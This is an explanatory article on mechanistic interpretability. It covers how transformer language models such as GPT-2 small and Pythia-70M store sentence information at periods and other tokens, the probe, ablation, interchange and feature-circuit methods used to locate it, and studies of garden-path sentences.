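# How language models store and carry information from one sentence to the next

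## Where a transformer can keep what a sentence said

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token of the text and have no separate store for sentences. A model that answers a question about a paragraph has to use what the paragraph's sentences said, so that content must be somewhere in the token vectors. Finding out where is a task for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the detailed work has used small models, and a good part of it has focused on the punctuation mark that ends a sentence.

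### Information that belongs to the whole sentence

Sentence-level information is what a sentence conveys as a whole but no single word in it conveys alone, such as who did what to whom. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain", which use the same words to describe different events. Adding up the vectors of the words cannot distinguish the two sentences, because the sum is the same in any order. The word-vector systems that preceded today's models had this problem. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts that they gave each word one fixed vector, and that averaging the vectors of a phrase lost the way its words fitted together.

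Sentiment is another case. "Fail" is a negative word, but "You never fail" is a compliment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the vectors of the language model GPT-2 small that separates positive words from negative ones. They then followed the negated word through the model in 27 examples. Between the first and the tenth layer, 78% to 100% of those words crossed to the opposite side, depending on how the researchers computed the direction.

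Truth works the same way, because no single word is true or false by itself. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, but replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes it true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses this swap in an experiment described below. A sentence can also state a rule, such as "Tall people are round", an example from *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025). The rule applies to nobody in particular until another sentence mentions a tall person, so the model has to keep it available for later text.

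Storing a truth value takes only one number, positive or negative, while storing "The captain helped the baker" takes three words and the role of each. Finding a truth value at some position therefore doesn't show that the model stores the whole sentence there.

### Tokens, layers and attention

The model first looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. In GPT-2 small, the table has 50,257 entries and each vector has 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's documentation. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing itself, that all layers read from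 and write to, and that keeps what a layer writes until a later layer removes it. Information that reaches a position in layer 3 can therefore still be there for layer 10.

Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward block works on every position separately. Attention moves information from one position to another, and nothing else in a transformer does. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of one head at position i, in slightly different notation, as

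Σ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the previous layer's output vector at position j. The matrix W is fixed after training and determines which part of xⱼ the head copies, and in what form. The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and change with the text. The head computes a "query" from the vector at i and a "key" from the vector at each j, and a close match between query and key gives position j a large weight. So the head selects where to copy from and what to copy in separate operations, and a head in a late layer can use the output of a head in an early layer in either one.

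The condition j ≤ i means that a position has access to itself and to earlier positions, but never to later ones. In "Harry is tall", the vector at "Harry" cannot contain anything about Harry's height, in any layer, because "tall" comes later. A single vector can hold both the name and the height only at "tall" or a later position. A head reads the output of earlier layers, so information that has to move between positions three times in succession needs at least three layers. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the final position alone.

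### Why the period is a natural place, and why the model need not use it

McCoy and colleagues reason that the period is the earliest position at which the whole sentence is available, and that a model might benefit from having one place where the sentence's content accumulates. Attention at the last word already reaches every other word, but until the period appears, the sentence might continue. For example, "and heavy" could still follow "round".

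The period is also useful to researchers because its starting vector contains no information about the sentence it ends. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of true and false sentences in small models, ends every sentence with a period for this reason. Both sentences in a pair then have the same last token, so any information there about how their content differs must have come from other positions. Comparisons at the last word are less clear. When Marks and Tegmark plotted vectors from the final word instead of the punctuation mark, sentences ending in "China" sometimes clustered together regardless of whether they were true.

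A transformer still doesn't have to store anything at the period, because attention at a later question can go straight back to any word. Some older designs did force information through a single vector. McCoy and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to reverse a list of letters. One half of each network compresses the list into one vector, and the other half receives only that vector, so if the network succeeds, the vector must contain the list. BERT, an earlier transformer, has a special token for classifying a text, but no one designated the period for storing a sentence. A head in GPT-2 small can pass on only 64 numbers' worth of a vector (768 divided among 12 heads), so moving a whole sentence to its period probably takes several heads or several layers. Experiments are needed to find out whether training leads a model to do this.

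### Three arrangements for one small problem

Chauhan and colleagues illustrate their task with this prompt: "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The model must answer true, false or unknown. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompt has thirteen positions, and the answer comes from the vector at the last one, the question mark. The content of the first sentence could reach that vector in three ways.

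*The information stays at the words.* In an early layer, a head copies "Harry" to the position of "tall", and a head copies "tall people" to the position of "round" in the rule. Nothing more happens until the question. Then a head at the question mark finds the "tall" that belongs to Harry. Another head uses that result to find the rule, so it must be in a later layer. GPT-2 small certainly has parts that could do this kind of copying. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes its "mover heads", which copy words from the context to the output.

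*It gathers at a boundary token*, a mark that ends a sentence or clause. Heads at the first period collect the fact about Harry, and heads at the second collect the rule. Each period then holds a sentence summary, a vector at one position that carries content from the whole sentence and that later computation uses. The question mark can draw on these two vectors and ignore the seven words before them. The second period can also read the first, so a model that works this way could reach "Harry is round" before the question begins.

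*The content moves forward to the place of the answer.* Attention heads at the question mark bring in the content of both sentences early, and the remaining layers work out the answer within the vector at that position. The content may pass through the periods on the way or come directly from the words. Every arrangement ends with some information at the question mark, but in this one the content arrives well before the model has worked out the answer.

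Researchers could tell the three apart by erasing vectors halfway through the layers. They call this ablation, and the simplest version sets every number in a vector to zero.

| Where "Harry is tall" sits halfway up | Erase the first period | Erase the words of the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| At the word "tall" | The answer survives | The answer fails |
| At the first period | The answer fails | The answer survives |
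| At the question mark | The answer survives | The answer survives |

The table assumes that the period is erased at the right layer. If it is erased too early, the next layers can refill it from the words, which are still intact, and erasing it after the question mark has received the information is too late. A model that gathers information at the period should therefore fail only when the erasure falls in a band of middle layers. If a model stores the same fact in two places, erasing either one may reduce its accuracy only partly. A failure also doesn't prove that the period stored the information. Periods often draw heavy attention for reasons that have little to do with content (such tokens are called attention sinks), and zeroing one can disrupt the heads that depend on it.

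Real models combine these arrangements. Tigges and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes a made-up film review. The review might call the movie incredible, say that the writer enjoyed it, and begin its conclusion with "This movie is". They found a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for a given behaviour, made up of nine attention heads. Some heads at the final position read the adjective and the verb directly. Other heads first write the sentiment to the second occurrence of "movie", and the final position also reads it from there. A summary can therefore be stored at a noun, not only at punctuation.

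Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, on the true sentence about Toronto and the false one about Chicago, each followed by a request for a verdict. They then copied vectors one at a time from the true run into the false run and measured how far the answer shifted towards "TRUE". Vectors mattered in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and its period), and the position of the answer. The effects at the name and at the answer are weak evidence about storage. The two prompts differ at the name, so the difference has to enter there, and the vectors at the answer position already decode to words like "true". The effect at the end of the statement is stronger evidence, because a model that computed its verdict directly from the city and the country would not have needed that position.

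### GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M

Two models recur in this research. GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers and, according to its Hugging Face model card, 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pythia-70M has 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. It belongs to a suite of models in eight sizes, up to 12 billion parameters, that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for research and describe in *Pythia* (2023). The team trained all of them on public text in the same order and published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. Only 18.9 million of Pythia-70M's parameters lie outside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, compared with about 85 million in GPT-2 small.

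Researchers study models far smaller than current systems mostly for practical reasons. Testing each position in each layer on the Harry prompt takes 156 runs in GPT-2 small and 78 in Pythia-70M. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, it would take 1,248 runs, each needing much more computation. These counts cover only one prompt and don't include tests of individual heads. McCoy and colleagues needed a little over 3,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips to analyse one 20-billion-parameter model on six tasks. Researchers also need a model's weights to look inside it, which rules out many of the leading commercial systems. Elhage and colleagues studied even smaller models than GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, using transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, because they thought researchers should understand the simplest models first and work upwards.

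Results from a small model may not hold for other models. Chauhan and colleagues found that GPT-2 small depends on its periods and question marks far more than the DeepSeek and Gemma models do, and those had only 1.3 and 2 billion parameters. Since the three models also differ in design and training, size may not be the cause. Marks and Tegmark saw information gather at the end of a statement in the largest LLaMA-2 model too, with 70 billion parameters, but there the effect depended more on the context.

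## Methods for locating stored sentence information

Researchers use four methods to find where a model stores information from a sentence, including erasing vectors, as in the Harry example. The simplest method reads information out of a vector without changing the model. The other three change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output, because only a change can show whether the model uses the information. A positive result from each method shows more than a positive result from the previous method, although the last method relies on estimates that researchers have to check by ablation.

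### Decoding with a trained probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of a text from one of the model's internal vectors. To find out whether the vector at a period contains the sentence's truth value, the researcher collects true and false sentences, runs the model on each, and saves the vector at the period in one layer. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the results and a constant together, and predicts "true" if the total is positive. The researcher uses most of the sentences to train the weights and the rest to test the probe. Repeating this for other layers and positions shows how accuracy varies across them.

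A linear probe needs to be tested on sentences it was not trained on. It can sort almost any 769 of GPT-2 small's 768-number vectors into two groups, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on a small training set is not evidence that the vectors encode the property. The test sentences must also avoid accidental links between the property and particular words. If most of the false sentences mention Canada, a probe that detects "Canada" will seem to detect falsehood.

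Even when a probe's high score is sound, it shows only that the information is present. Hanna and Mueller (2024) raise this objection in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* to earlier work that reconstructed grammatical structure from model vectors. Probes often detect information that the model doesn't use. Such information can build up in the residual stream, for example when a head that copies one piece of information to the period also copies others that tend to occur with it.

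A low score is also inconclusive. Suppose two numbers in the vector have the same sign for true sentences and opposite signs for false ones. The vector encodes the truth value, but no weighted sum of the two numbers separates true sentences from false ones, so a linear probe misses it.

### Ablation

Chauhan and colleagues used ablation to test the role of periods and question marks in three models, which they first trained on questions about facts and rules until the models answered 93% to 96% correctly. They ran each model on texts with known answers, replaced some of the vectors with zeros after a chosen layer, and let the remaining layers finish. They then compared the accuracy with that of the intact model. To test whether the punctuation positions were necessary, they zeroed only those positions and checked whether the model failed. To test whether they were sufficient, they zeroed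 all the other positions and checked whether the model still succeeded.

The two versions can give different results. If the first period in the Harry prompt holds the fact and the second holds the rule, both periods are necessary but neither is sufficient. If the model keeps everything it needs at each of two positions, either position is sufficient, so neither is necessary. After the last layer, the final position is necessary and sufficient for every task because the answer comes from there alone, so a result at the question mark is informative only if it occurs in an earlier layer.

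The most common error is to overlook the disruption that zeroing itself causes. A vector of zeros almost never occurs in the model's normal operation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that such values can break a model even when the ablated part was unimportant. This could happen through attention, because zeroing one position changes a head's weights on all the others. Suppose a head normally gives a period 60% of its weight, but gives it almost none once it is zeroed. The combined weight on the other positions then rises from 40% to nearly 100%, so the head writes about two and a half times as much of their content as usual, which alone might make the model fail.

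A gentler option is mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average over many texts. At a period, the average keeps what all periods have in common, including much of what attracts attention to them, and removes what distinguishes one sentence from another. Li and Subramani (2026) ran the main experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with both zeros and means. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for single neurons. The choice made little difference, but they zeroed only the outputs of individual parts. Zeroing the whole vector at a position also erases the token's identity and, in GPT-2, its position in the text, so the agreement may not hold in that case.

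Later layers can also compensate for damage. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 2 points only when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 1 point, so the experiment understates its contribution by two thirds. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper on the subject by McGrath and colleagues, is the source of the zeroing procedure that Chauhan and colleagues used. To keep an erased period from regaining information, a researcher can zero it in all later layers as well, but that puts the model in an even more unusual state.

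Ablating punctuation needs a control that ablates as many other tokens. Suppose a model answers 96% of questions correctly, and 40% after a researcher zeroes three punctuation marks in each prompt. If zeroing three random words leaves the accuracy at 85%, the punctuation is special. If three random words bring it down to 42%, the experiment has shown only that the model can't cope with three zeroed positions. Li and Subramani use a measure that builds in this comparison:

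necessity = (accuracy after the random ablation − accuracy after the ablation of interest) / accuracy of the intact model

They apply it to selected parts of the network and use random parts of the same number and type as the control. In the punctuation example, it gives 0.47 for the selected parts and 0.02 for the random ones. Chauhan and colleagues tested necessity and sufficiency only for punctuation, and suggest testing other tokens in future work.

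Matching the number of tokens is not quite enough, because one of the three punctuation marks in the Harry prompt is the question mark, where the model forms its answer, and no ordinary word occupies such a position. A fair control would compare the two periods with two words and test the question mark separately.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces a vector with one that the model computed for a different text, as Marks and Tegmark did with the Toronto and Chicago sentences. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that this has an advantage over zeroing because the replaced part only takes values that the model actually produces. The resulting combination of vectors can still be unusual, since the replacement comes from a different text than the rest.

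The experiment uses two texts, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls the base input and the source input. The base can be the Harry prompt, whose answer is "true". The source is the same prompt with "Harry is short", and its answer is "unknown" because no rule covers short people. The researcher runs the model on the source and saves the vector at the first period in, say, layer 5. Then the researcher runs the model on the base, replaces the vector at the same period and layer with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes to "unknown", the vector at the period seems to have carried Harry's height.

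Over many pairs of texts, the share of successes is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Chauhan and colleagues define it as the mean of an indicator:

IIA = (1/N) · Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ], summed over the pairs i = 1 to N

Here yᵢ is the model's answer after the swap in pair i, and ŷᵢ is the answer that fits the inserted content. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) measures IIA at every layer and token position of its GPT-2 models to trace how the information that determines whether a marker is singular or plural moves through the network.

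**How many matches occur without any transfer**

Raw IIA is easy to misread because it can be well above zero even when the swap has no effect. Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of texts, every text has the answer true, false or unknown, and the intact model always answers correctly. If the three answers are equally common and the researcher pairs the texts at random, the two texts will have the same answer in about a third of the pairs, say 34. If the swap has no effect, the model keeps giving the base answer, which is also the expected answer in those 34 pairs, so IIA is 34%.

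If the swap transfers the content in a third of the pairs, 22 of the other 66 will match as well. IIA is then 56%, which sounds as if most of the swaps worked. Subtracting the baseline gives the true share:

(IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.33

The researcher could instead keep only the 66 pairs whose answers differ, so that a swap with no effect scores zero. But the swap might damage the model. If the damaged model guesses evenly among three answers, it will give the expected one in 22 of the 66 pairs, the same number as if the swap had transferred the information in a third of them. The two cases differ only in the model's answers to the other 44 pairs.

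| Effect of the swap, in 66 pairs with different answers | Source answer | Base answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Transfers the content in a third of the pairs | 22 | 44 | 0 |
| Damages the model, which then guesses | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Transfers the content every time | 66 | 0 | 0 |

The third answer belongs to neither text, so it is a sign of damage. This test works only if a damaged model's answers vary. In the Harry experiment, the expected answer after the swap is "unknown", but a model that had lost the fact might also output "unknown". One of the sample pairs in Chauhan and colleagues has this weakness, since its expected answer changes from true to unknown.

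The baseline may also explain one of their results. When they swapped the last word of rules such as "All blue things are nice", IIA stayed at about 40% or higher in all layers of all three models. They take this as evidence that the models keep using the word throughout. But after the last layer, a swap at that word cannot affect the answer, so if IIA is still near 40% there, about 40% of answers match without any transfer. For if-then rules, IIA fell to about 5% in the later layers of GPT-2, so those pairs probably had a lower baseline.

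In a better design, the expected answer is one that neither text would produce. Mueller and colleagues use addition, with 17 + 25 as the base, which requires carrying a 1, and 30 + 47 as the source, which doesn't. If a researcher transfers only the carry information from the source to the base, the model should answer 32, which is wrong for both sums and which a damaged model would rarely produce by chance. In the best layer, the most successful method reached an IIA of 65% in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 44% in Gemma 2 (2 billion).

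**What a high score still leaves open**

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100% means that the hypothesis about the model is at least partly wrong. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network with two true-or-false inputs that answers correctly for all four combinations. The hypothesis has two intermediate variables, and each can be swapped between 16 ordered pairs of inputs. Six of the 32 swaps gave an output that the hypothesis ruled out, so the IIA was 81.25%.

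An average success rate also doesn't show whether the successes form a pattern. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used a stricter summary in a study of BERT. It took 1,000 examples, linked each pair for which the swap succeeded in both directions, and looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. The hypothesis holds for every swap within such a group.

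Swapping a whole vector transfers all the information in it. If the source sentence is longer than the base sentence, the vector inserted at the period may carry information about length as well as content. Distributed alignment search, one of the methods Mueller and colleagues tested, limits the swap to a few directions within the vector. It starts with random directions and adjusts them so that the swap produces the expected answer as often as possible. It did best overall in the benchmark. Because it is trained to produce the expected answers, its score is meaningful only on pairs it was not trained on.

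### Feature circuits and attribution patching

Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis to start from. Feature circuits are for cases in which the researcher doesn't know in advance what the model is tracking. They rest on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a vector down into recognisable parts. The single numbers in a vector, which researchers often call neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector x as a sum of fixed directions vᵢ, the features, each multiplied by an activation fᵢ:

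x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

The vector b is the same for every text. Training penalises both the error and the sum of the activations, so most activations are zero for any one token. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features, 64 times as many as there are numbers in a vector. The error term contained between 1% and 15% of the variance, and they kept it as a part of the model that they could not interpret.

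To build a circuit, the researcher supplies texts and a measure m of the model's output. For the choice between "is" and "are", m can be the difference between their log probabilities. The researcher then estimates how much each feature affects m, keeps the features whose effect is above a threshold, and does the same for the connections between them. People then label each feature by reading texts on which it is highly active. The resulting graph connects the words to the prediction through labelled features.

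When all the texts follow one template, Marks and colleagues keep token positions separate, so the graph can show where a sentence's content is stored. For other texts, they sum each feature's effects over all positions, and the finished circuit doesn't show whether the feature acted at a word or at a period.

**Estimating the effect of a feature**

The exact way to measure a feature's effect is to set it to zero and run the model again. Pythia-70M has three autoencoders in each of its six layers, which makes almost 590,000 features at every token position, so testing them one at a time is impractical. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two numbers, the feature's activation a and the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes with a:

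effect ≈ a · ∂m/∂a

This estimate multiplies a slope by a distance, and it is accurate if m changes at a steady rate between 0 and a. It fails when the effect levels off. Suppose m rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the activation in this text is 4. Zeroing the feature would lower m by 1, but the slope at 4 is zero, so the estimate is 4 × 0 = 0 and the researcher discards a feature that matters.

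Integrated gradients solve this by taking the slope at several points between zero and the actual activation and averaging. With K evenly spaced points, and m′ for the slope, the estimate is

effect ≈ a · (1/K) · Σ m′(k·a/K), summed over k = 1 to K

With ten points, the slopes in the example are taken at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 4. The first two slopes are 1 and the other eight are 0, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, close to the true value of 1. More points bring the estimate closer, because the total change over an interval equals the average slope times the interval's length. Hanna and Mueller use ten steps in their study of garden-path sentences.

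How much averaging improves the estimate depends on where in the model a feature sits. Marks and colleagues found that the single-slope estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the first feed-forward block and the early residual stream, which matter because all later layers build on them. Hanna and colleagues applied both methods to the 32,491 connections between the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small. On a subject-verb agreement task, the single-slope method produced useless circuits until they were allowed to include 1,000 connections. The averaged version gave a high score to the essential connection from the input to the first feed-forward block and avoided the problem.

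**Checking the circuit**

Because the effects are estimates, the researcher has to test the finished circuit. The usual test ablates everything outside it and asks how much of the model's behaviour remains. The answer is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), where m is the metric, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 3 for the full model, 2.5 for the circuit and 1 with everything ablated, faithfulness is (2.5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.75. Subtracting m(∅) removes any preference the model has without information about the particular text. On subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues recovered most of Pythia-70M's behaviour with fewer than 100 features, but needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. They counted only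 features and neurons from layer 2 on and left the earlier layers intact.

A value far from 1 means that the circuit is missing something important. Hanna and Mueller's two garden-path circuits scored 0.20 and 3.48. The first recovers a fifth of the behaviour. The second produces more of the behaviour than the full model does, so the parts it leaves out must reduce it. A value near 1 doesn't prove that a circuit is complete, because omitted parts that help and omitted parts that hinder can cancel out.

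Measuring each connection's effect exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit. Mueller and colleagues scored circuits by how far their faithfulness was from 1 across many circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Random circuits scored 0.75 in GPT-2 small and 0.72 in the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Testing every connection exactly gave 0.02 in GPT-2 small but only 0.49 in Qwen, where estimates from averaged gradients gave 0.02. The exact test may have done worse because it used fewer examples, since it needs more compute. Like the gradient estimates, it also considers removing only one connection at a time, and the effects of removing several together may not add up.

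Human raters found the features that Marks and colleagues studied much easier to interpret than neurons. But when Mueller and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether features isolate a given variable, features from publicly available autoencoders did no better than neurons. A feature with a readable label may therefore contain only part of a variable, or may contain other information as well.

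### How consistent and how specific circuits are

A circuit can pass these tests but tell us little about a particular task if the model uses the same parts for every task. Li and Subramani examined this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They ran the analysis once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the units, and once with the individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the units kept in at least half of the examples.

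They measured consistency as the share of one example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit with the average loss when they ablate another task's circuit. They found circuits with two estimation methods, the averaged gradients described above and relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network.

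| Measure and estimation method | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median), averaged gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median), relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from the task's own circuit, averaged gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra loss from the task's own circuit, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and blocks recur across examples but are barely specific to their task. With averaged gradients, removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons are task-specific, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Sparse-autoencoder features, tested only in Gemma 2, behaved much like neurons.

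The lack of specificity comes largely from shared feed-forward blocks. In one Llama model, 17 units belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which sent 7.9 times as much attention to the beginning-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt, which is typical of an attention sink. Some circuits were more specific. In comparisons of addition with other tasks, removing only the heads and blocks exclusive to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

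The circuits also depended heavily on the estimation method. For the same task, the two methods found circuits that overlapped by 0.23, measured as the number of shared heads and blocks divided by the number in at least one of the circuits. For two different tasks, the method of averaging gradients found circuits that overlapped by 0.56. A list of important heads may therefore reflect the method as much as the task.

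Li and Subramani suggest that shared parts could be a real property of the models, since a general ability to retrieve and combine information would help with many tasks. But overlap alone can't show that two tasks use the same mechanism. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a word's category with one for naming a capital's country. The two shared 0.58 of their heads and blocks by the same measure. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task.

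The models in the 2026 study were small by current standards, and none of the tasks required several steps or a long answer, so larger models might divide their work differently. But researchers can still test for specificity at boundary tokens in any model. If zeroing the periods harms a task that doesn't depend on the earlier sentences just as much, the loss of a stored fact doesn't fully explain the damage.

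## How a small model builds up structure within a sentence

A period can store a sentence's meaning only if the model has worked out how the words fit together. The model does this from left to right, often before the words that settle the structure have appeared. Psychologists use garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest a structure that later words rule out, to study the same process in people. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" to be what the politician signed. If the next word is "was", "the bill" must be the subject of a new clause, and readers slow down there. Hanna and Mueller used fragments like this one to find which features of Pythia-70M track sentence structure, and repeated the main experiments on Gemma-2-2b.

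### Two fragments with two readings each

They analysed two kinds of fragment, with 24 examples of each. Changing the verb removes the ambiguity in either direction.

| | "After the politician signed the bill" | "The guitarist knew the song" |
|---|---|---|
| Garden-path reading | The bill is what the politician signed | The song is what the guitarist knew |
| Next token that fits it | Comma | Period |
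| Other reading | The bill is the subject of the main clause | The song is the subject of a clause, as in "knew the song was too long" |
| Next token that fits it | "was" | "was" |
| Verb that allows only the garden-path reading | "rejected" | "wrote" |
| Verb that allows only the other reading | "arrived" | "said" |

The measure of the model's behaviour is the difference between the probabilities of the two next tokens:

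m = p(GP) − p(non-GP)

p(GP) is the probability of the comma or period, and p(non-GP) is the probability of "was". If the model gives the comma a probability of 0.10 and "was" a probability of 0.04, m is 0.06 and the model leans towards the garden-path reading.

Pythia-70M favoured the garden-path reading in the politician fragments and the other reading in the guitarist fragments. This matches human reading times, which are shorter at words like "was" in the guitarist sentences. Changing the verb moved m in the expected direction, but "arrived" only brought it down to about zero. Writers normally put a comma after the verb in such a sentence, and adding it made the model favour "was". Hanna and Mueller excluded a third kind of fragment, such as "The woman brought the mail", because the model gave very low probabilities to both tokens they were comparing.

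Both garden-path tokens are punctuation marks, so m largely measures whether the model predicts a boundary. The features that affect m at "bill" therefore show what the model has computed about the clause before any punctuation ends it.

### From single words to clauses

Hanna and Mueller estimated each feature's effect on m with averaged gradients and kept every feature whose effect exceeded 0.1. This left 65 features for the politician fragments and 155 for the guitarist fragments. They labelled all of them by hand because language models were poor at labelling features that depend on syntax.

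Most of the features are word detectors in the starting vectors or the first two layers, each active on one particular word. One in layer 0, for example, is active only on "the". Slightly more general features respond to any noun or any past-tense verb. In higher layers, features respond to a word's role in its sentence. A feature in layer 3 is active on the subjects of clauses that complete a verb, such as "song" in "knew the song was too long". A feature in layer 4 is active on objects and on nouns in prepositional phrases, much like the accusative case in languages that mark it. Another in layer 4 is active wherever a subordinate clause could end, given only the words so far.

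In the politician fragment, the computation seems to go as follows. Early features identify "signed" and "bill" at their own positions. Attention then has to bring information about the verb to "bill", because the prediction after "bill" depends on whether the verb is "signed" or "arrived". In the upper layers, some features at "bill" mark it as an object or as a possible end of the clause, and these raise the probability of the comma. Others mark it as a subject and raise the probability of "was". Hanna and Mueller did not test the connections between features, so their results don't show whether the clause-end feature depends on the object feature or only tends to appear with it.

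Parts of the circuit have little to do with structure. The detector for "the" influences m, although the word fits both readings equally well. Other features are active on almost all text, or follow no pattern that the researchers could name.

In the published circuits, the features that favour the garden-path reading have negative scores. The negative sign makes sense if a score is the change in m when the researcher removes the feature, which has the opposite sign to the estimate a · ∂m/∂a.

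### Reversing the preferred reading

To check their labels, Hanna and Mueller changed the features directly. In the politician fragments, they set the object detectors at "bill" to 0 and the subject detectors there to 2.0. They also set the clause-end detectors to 2.0 at "signed" and to 0 at "bill", as if the clause had ended at the verb. The model then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. In the guitarist fragments, they turned on the object detectors and turned off the detectors for subjects and for verbs of embedded clauses. The period then became more likely than "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect in either case. They got the same result on a larger benchmark, with 7,952 sentences of the politician kind and 7,948 of the guitarist kind.

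The value of 2.0 is high, since features for either reading had an average activation between 0.27 and 0.41 on the unaltered fragments. The intervention therefore made some of them five to seven times as strong as usual. The experiment shows that these features can decide the outcome and that their labels correctly indicate which reading they favor. It shows less about how much they contribute at normal strength.

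In Gemma-2-2b, the same kind of change reversed which continuation was more likely for the politician fragments. For the guitarist fragments, the probability of a period rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, and the probability of "was" fell to one in a billion. The period was now more likely than "was", but the two tokens together had less than half a percent of the probability, so some other continuation had probably become more likely than either.

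### Evidence for both readings at once

Psycholinguists disagree about whether readers follow one structure at a time or several in parallel. Hanna and Mueller tested this in Pythia-70M by recording how many of the labelled features in layers 3 to 5 were active on each ambiguous fragment. In both kinds of fragment, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. If every fragment had activated features for only one reading, the two averages could not both exceed one half, so at least some fragments must have activated features for both. Each feature is inactive on almost all text, so this overlap is unlikely to be accidental.

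They also trained a probe that takes the vectors of two words and predicts whether one grammatically depends on the other. For the verb and the final noun, it gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where the probe worked poorly. This is weaker evidence, because the probe also tended to give some probability to the impossible reading in the unambiguous fragments, such as those with "arrived".

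A model can have features for both readings active without detecting that the sentence is ambiguous. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether the model has any mechanism that represents the two readings as mutually exclusive.

Keeping several readings open could explain why language models underestimate how difficult garden-path sentences are for people. A model that has kept the second reading gives "was" a fairly high probability, while a reader who has committed to the first does not expect it. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested this idea with recurrent networks that build syntax trees as they predict words, limiting how many trees a network could keep. The garden-path effect grew when the networks kept fewer trees, but it stayed far below the human effect even when they kept only a single, wrong tree. People therefore seem to do something more at the disambiguating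 word, such as rebuilding the structure.

### How much of the behaviour the circuits cover

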